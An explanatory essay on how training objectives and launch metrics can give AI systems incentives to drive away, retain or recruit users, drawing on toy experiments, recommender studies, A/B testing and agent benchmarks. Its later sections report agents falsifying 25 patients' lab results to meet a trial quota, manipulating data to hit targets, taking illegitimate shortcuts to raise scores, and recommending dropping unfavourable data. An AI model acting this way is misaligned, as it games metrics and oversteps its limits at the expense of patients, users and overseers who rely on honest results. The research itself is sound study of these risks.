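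In the example, the incentive to drive the 20 away exists whenever the owner scores the assistant by its average. It is hidden from a system that adjusts each reply only according to the rating that reply receives, because the rise in the average after people leave doesn't affect those adjustments. It is revealed to a system that learns from next month's average, which reflects that rise. That system might still not act on the incentive, because predicting which replies make people quit could be too hard, or there could be an easier way to raise the average.

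Even if a system's incentive to drive users away is hidden from it, its behaviour can still cause them to leave, as happened when models were retrained on the users who remained. The system also has no incentive to keep users unless its designer adds one.

A designer can accidentally reveal an incentive by changing the training method so that the learner takes later outcomes into account, even if the score stays exactly the same.

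### Two small tests

A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because the incentive is hidden or too difficult to exploit. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two problems simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. This increases its squared error by about 0.25 now and, if the other number normally has a variance of 1, reduces it by 1 in the next round.

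The second is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by one point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its present reward, so it should defect.

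Ordinary training passed both tests. The researchers then added an *outer loop*, a process that selects among trained systems by their results. They used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed the tests by giving up present performance for a later gain, even though the measure of performance had not changed.

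Learners failed even when the outer loop acted after every round, so the delay when it judges them after several rounds, by which time earlier cooperation has paid off, can't be the only explanation. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. If one of them defects, it earns 0.5, so the outer loop replaces a second learner with a copy of it. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −0.5. After that, both defectors earn −0.5 while the others earn 0, and the outer loop replaces the defectors with cooperators.

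An outer loop is not always necessary. Q-learning, a standard method, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, although it too valued only the present reward. The learner seldom changed its move, so when it cooperated it had usually cooperated the round before, which made cooperating look better than it was. This happened only with particular starting conditions, but it shows that making a learner short-sighted does not reliably hide an incentive.

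One remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the problem after every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. In these tests it reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, although in one setup with small populations learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### The news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. One reader arrives at each step, and readers of more loyal types arrive more often. The system predicts which article the reader will click and puts an article at the top of the page. That article changes the loyalty of the reader's type, depending on how much they like it, and makes them more interested in similar articles.

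The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, then repeated them with population-based training that selected learners by accuracy. With this selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers changed faster, and readers' interests changed both faster and further. When the researchers compared systems at the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above about 60% accuracy, and less change below that. They suggest that only fairly strong learners could pick up on the incentive.

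This is good evidence that an outer loop can strengthen the incentive to change who is served. But the researchers built the simulation so that the readers would drift anyway, and after a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader was left. The results also depended on the reader types being about equally common at the start and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

When the researchers combined context swapping with population-based training, it had no significant effect on how far or how fast the readers changed. They think it is unsuitable for this problem because the copies of the site develop different audiences, so the best behaviour in one copy may not be the best in another.

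The simulation also cannot be used to distinguish an average objective from a summed one, because the same system scores best on both. Exactly one reader arrives at each step, however many kinds of reader have lost interest, so the total number of correct predictions is the accuracy multiplied by a fixed number of steps.

### What the training signal counts

A company that reports a total may still train its models in a way that doesn't reward a larger total. Training usually processes logged interactions in fixed-size batches, so the same model is best under a sum or a mean, as with a fixed set of users. The sum makes each adjustment larger by a constant factor, which a designer can cancel by lowering the learning rate.

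Letting the batch size vary would not create a membership incentive either. If each day's log formed one batch, the sum would produce larger adjustments after busy days. But the log already exists when training begins, so these adjustments would not push the model towards whatever made the day busy. A model trained on single interactions therefore gets no reward for attracting users, regardless of the objective its owner describes to investors.

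This changes when the training signal includes later results. Suppose the assistant can drive the 20 away only by serving them so badly that they score 0 for a month and then leave. The table gives the mean of the monthly averages over different periods.

| Months counted | Help the 20 | Drive the 20 away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 7.47 |
| 12 | 7.4 | 7.87 |

A system that looks one or two months ahead does better by helping. From three months on, it does better by driving people away. The same happens if the system discounts the future, counting each month at a fraction γ of the month before. Driving people away costs 1 point in the first month and gains 0.6 in every later one, so it wins if:

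0.6 × γ / (1 − γ) > 1, which means γ > 0.625

With this average, a longer horizon makes driving people away worthwhile, even though a designer might lengthen it to promote lasting satisfaction. Under the sum, helping scores 740 a month and driving people away scores 640, so helping is better over any period.

The incentive also depends on whether people who leave stay in the denominator. Reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards in each series of steps, or *episode*, and averages over episodes. If each user's first year is one episode, someone who leaves adds zero for every remaining month but still counts as an episode. For the 100 original users, the yearly average is 88.8 if the system helps the 20 and 76.8 if it drives them away. This average therefore penalises losing them, as does the average over everyone who ever enrolled.

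An objective that sums scores over all future sessions rewards keeping users, getting more sessions from each, and recruiting new users, as long as the system can influence these things and the scores are positive.

### Prolonging and ending episodes

Reinforcement learners with only positive rewards may prolong a task, and those with only negative rewards may end it early. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found both effects in programs that learn a task by imitating an expert. A second program rewards each step according to how closely it resembles the expert's behaviour. One common formula for this reward is always positive and another is always negative.

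In their simplest example, the expert reaches a goal in two steps. A learner could instead step forward, step back, and then step forward twice to the goal. By their figures for the positive formula, the expert's route earns a total of about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06. The step back earns almost nothing, but it lets the learner collect the reward for the first step again.

They then tested how much of a learner's success could come from the sign of the reward alone. In a simulated hopping task, they gave the learner the same positive reward for every step and showed it no demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because it kept earning rewards as long as it stayed upright. On tasks where a robot arm had to finish as quickly as possible, a learner with only positive rewards failed completely, despite having 600 human demonstrations to copy.

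An objective that sums over users creates a similar incentive, but these learners controlled only their own episodes and had no users to recruit or lose.

The researchers fixed the problem by learning a reward for what follows an episode, instead of automatically assigning zero. The equivalent for a service would be to score how people fare after they leave (their outside option).

### Raising accuracy by declining cases

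A classifier can raise its average in a similar way by declining difficult cases. If its accuracy is 90%, declining a patient it has an 80% chance of diagnosing correctly raises its expected accuracy on the cases it accepts. If the objective is instead a sum that adds one point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, it should decline only patients it has less than a 50% chance of diagnosing correctly.

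In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text. The classifiers declined any case in which their confidence was below a threshold. As the researchers raised the threshold, average accuracy rose on all five, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less than other groups or even lost accuracy.

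On a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group when the classifier declined half of all cases. On a dataset of celebrity photos, accuracy for the worst group fell as the classifier declined more cases, because it often made wrong predictions about that group with high confidence.

In the X-ray dataset, the task was to find fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. Models can learn to detect the tube instead and miss patients who have fluid but no tube. Those patients may not have been diagnosed or treated yet, so they could have a lot to gain from a system that finds the fluid.

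These classifiers had no incentive to decline anyone, because the researchers trained them to answer every case and added the threshold afterwards. The results show that declining cases is an easy way to raise an average and that the gains can be very uneven across groups, but they do not show a system learning to decline people in order to raise the average. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, declining cases improved accuracy for every group, but this method requires data on each person's group during training.

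### Recommenders that look further ahead

Most evidence about longer horizons in real services comes from recommenders. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that optimising long-term engagement gives a system an incentive to change what people like, since some preferences are easier to satisfy. In their simulation, a system trained with reinforcement learning to optimise over a long horizon pushed users' preferences towards a single point. A system that considered only the next click did this too, but less. The long-horizon system was 35% worse on the researchers' measure of unwanted change.

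That study is about changes in users' preferences rather than in who uses the service, but the mechanism is the same. The longer horizon lets the system benefit from changing its users.

Companies have since tested longer horizons. *RecoMind* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with a one-step system in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. With reinforcement learning, people watched 8.85% more videos, and the number they watched for at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. The horizon was a single session, so this is evidence about prolonging visits rather than keeping users.

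*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a test with a much longer horizon at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The retention gain is small, at most 21,000 people for every 100 million users, but an objective that sums over users would reward it. Because retention also rose, the higher average probably did not come from losing light users.

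Pinterest, where people save images to look at later, has trained a recommender to account for whether they return to what they saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, in which clicks on saved items during later visits rose by roughly 1%. Another Pinterest paper, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), describes rewarding recommendations for what users do afterwards, and checking for longer-lasting gains by counting daily, weekly and monthly users.

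These results fit the prediction that long-horizon sums reward keeping users. They provide no evidence about recruitment, because the companies divided existing users into groups.

### Launch decisions as an outer loop

Even if a company trains every model one interaction at a time, its launch decisions form an outer loop in which engineers test many versions on users and keep those with the best results. If a version drives away users with low scores and the launch metric rewards that, the company may keep it without anyone intending this effect.

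There can be many such decisions. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) cites an estimate that Google ran about 12,000 experiments in 2009 and that about 10% led to changes, which would be around 1,200 rounds of selection.

Choosing between versions of a product by a per-user average can favour the worse one. A bug in one test made Microsoft's search engine Bing show very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because they clicked on more adverts. If Microsoft had chosen versions by those measures alone, it would have launched the one with the bug.

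To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly total of queries into three parts:

queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session)

"Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments: Five Puzzling Outcomes Explained" recommends increasing sessions per user, because satisfied people come back more often. The launch metric cannot include the number of users, because the design of the test determines how many people see each version. Experimenters have to assume that a better experience will attract more users later. An ordinary A/B test therefore cannot select for versions that recruit more users, even when the company wants to recruit them.

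A test comparing two versions of an assistant can favor the one that drives low scorers away if its average leaves out people who quit. Suppose 10,000 people are assigned to each version, with the same share of low scorers as before, and the new version drives away all 2,000 of its low scorers before a final survey. If everyone who stays answers, the new version averages 8 and the old one 7. Averaging over everyone assigned, with leavers scored as 0, would give the new version 6.4. Comparing how many people answered for each version would also expose the problem, because chance could not plausibly explain a gap between 8,000 and 10,000.

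Microsoft reports that about 6% of its A/B tests have this kind of mismatch. Most of the causes it describes are ordinary faults, such as assigning people incorrectly, but a version that changes how people use the product can also cause a mismatch. According to lukasvermeer.nl's *Taxonomy Of Causes*, people can leave a slower version before the software records them. The average for that version may then exclude the most impatient users.

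A membership change can also make a good version look bad. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test in which Microsoft increased a slideshow on the MSN home page from 12 slides to 16. Some readers became so active that a filter misclassified them as bots and excluded them. Measured engagement fell, and the test counted fewer users than expected. After the team corrected the filter, the results showed that engagement had risen considerably.

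In another of their examples, a new ranking method seemed to increase sessions per user both among people who saw extra links under a search result and among people who did not, but there was no significant change across all users. The new method had moved some people from the first group to the second. They were less active than the first group's average but more active than the second's, so moving them raised both averages. A launch rule based only on the group averages would have rewarded moving people between groups, which is also what happened when cancer patients were reclassified.

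The length of a test also affects which version is selected. In the earlier example, the version that drives people away lowers the average for the first month, so it would fail a short test that counted everyone. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a language model's replies change what users ask next, so the model also affects the conversations used to test it.

People in the outer loop have incentives of their own. Soumalias, Mudd and Zaidi (2026) note in *Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation* that the people who develop a platform's new features usually also choose what to test, and that their rewards depend on measured average effects, which tend to be too high. They argue that a significance threshold does not solve this problem.

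### Agents that reason from a stated metric

A language-model agent may act on a metric without being trained on it. If its owner asks it to raise average satisfaction to 8, it could work out that losing the 20 low scorers would be enough.

Arbital's *User maximization*, a short note on AI design, explains that if an AI has to maximise a quantity that depends partly on the user, the user is one of the things it can change. The same applies to who counts as a user. An agent asked for the highest average among "our users" is free to change who those users are, unless the objective names the people who had accounts on a certain date.

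There is some evidence of agents improving an average by dropping bad cases. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff analyse experiments. In some sessions, the agent recommended removing readings from unfavourable days. Some staff had openly asked for this, for example by asking it to find a valid reason to exclude a date that prevented a significant result.

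Daley and colleagues attribute this to the agent's eagerness to please, so the behavior isn't evidence that training gave the agent an incentive to raise averages. The agent dropped days rather than people, and staff still made the launch decisions. Meta now audits the sessions for such requests and wants launch decisions to use criteria fixed before the experiment.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the opposite kind, in which an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial. Only 30 of the 55 patients on file were eligible, and the other 25 had a lab result just above the limit. The agent decided without evidence that these results were errors and overwrote all 25 so that the patients would qualify.

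This is recruitment to meet a head count, much like what a summed objective would reward. It happened in a single run, where the instructions said the quota had to be met. But across 40 scenarios, agents also broke rules when the researchers mentioned a target without insisting on it. The share of runs with a serious violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25% for nine of the twelve models. When asked afterwards, most models judged the large majority of their own violations unethical.

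The results also varied with the setting. In two scenarios with nearly the same statistical task, models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article and in 4.5% when preparing a grant application. Newer models were not reliably better than older ones. The rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, so it would be risky to assume that a model will behave as well as its predecessor.

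*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning tasks that contained a deliberate shortcut to a better score. Agents took an illegitimate route in 57% of runs. The published rates do not include a separate figure for dropping hard cases, but they suggest that many agents will take an easy way to raise a score when they find one.

### What to expect from each setup

| Setup | Prediction | Tested or inferred |
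|---|---|---|
| One-step training on an average or a sum | No incentive to change who is served, though groups may still drift away | Tested in toy problems; ordinary training passed, Q-learning sometimes failed |
| Long-horizon average over current users | Drives away low scorers if the later gain exceeds the initial cost | Inferred |
| Long-horizon sum of positive scores | Keeps users, prolongs use and recruits anyone it can | Prolonging tested; recruiting inferred |
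| Outer selection | Favours versions that change membership in whichever direction raises the selection metric | Tested in one simulation, for accuracy; inferred for product launches |
| Agent reasoning from a stated metric | May remove or recruit people without any training on the metric | Breaking rules to meet a target tested, with one case of false recruitment; removing users inferred |

The prediction about one-step training is the most certain, because both the arithmetic of batches and the tests support it. The prediction about agents is the least certain, because an agent may see that removing people would raise the average and still refuse to do it. The large differences between models suggest that refusal depends heavily on how developers train them.

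No published experiment appears to compare an average with a sum when the learner controls who is served. Researchers could run one on the simulated news site with a fairly small change. They would make the number of arriving readers rise and fall with reader loyalty, then train the same system once on its accuracy and once on its total number of correct predictions.
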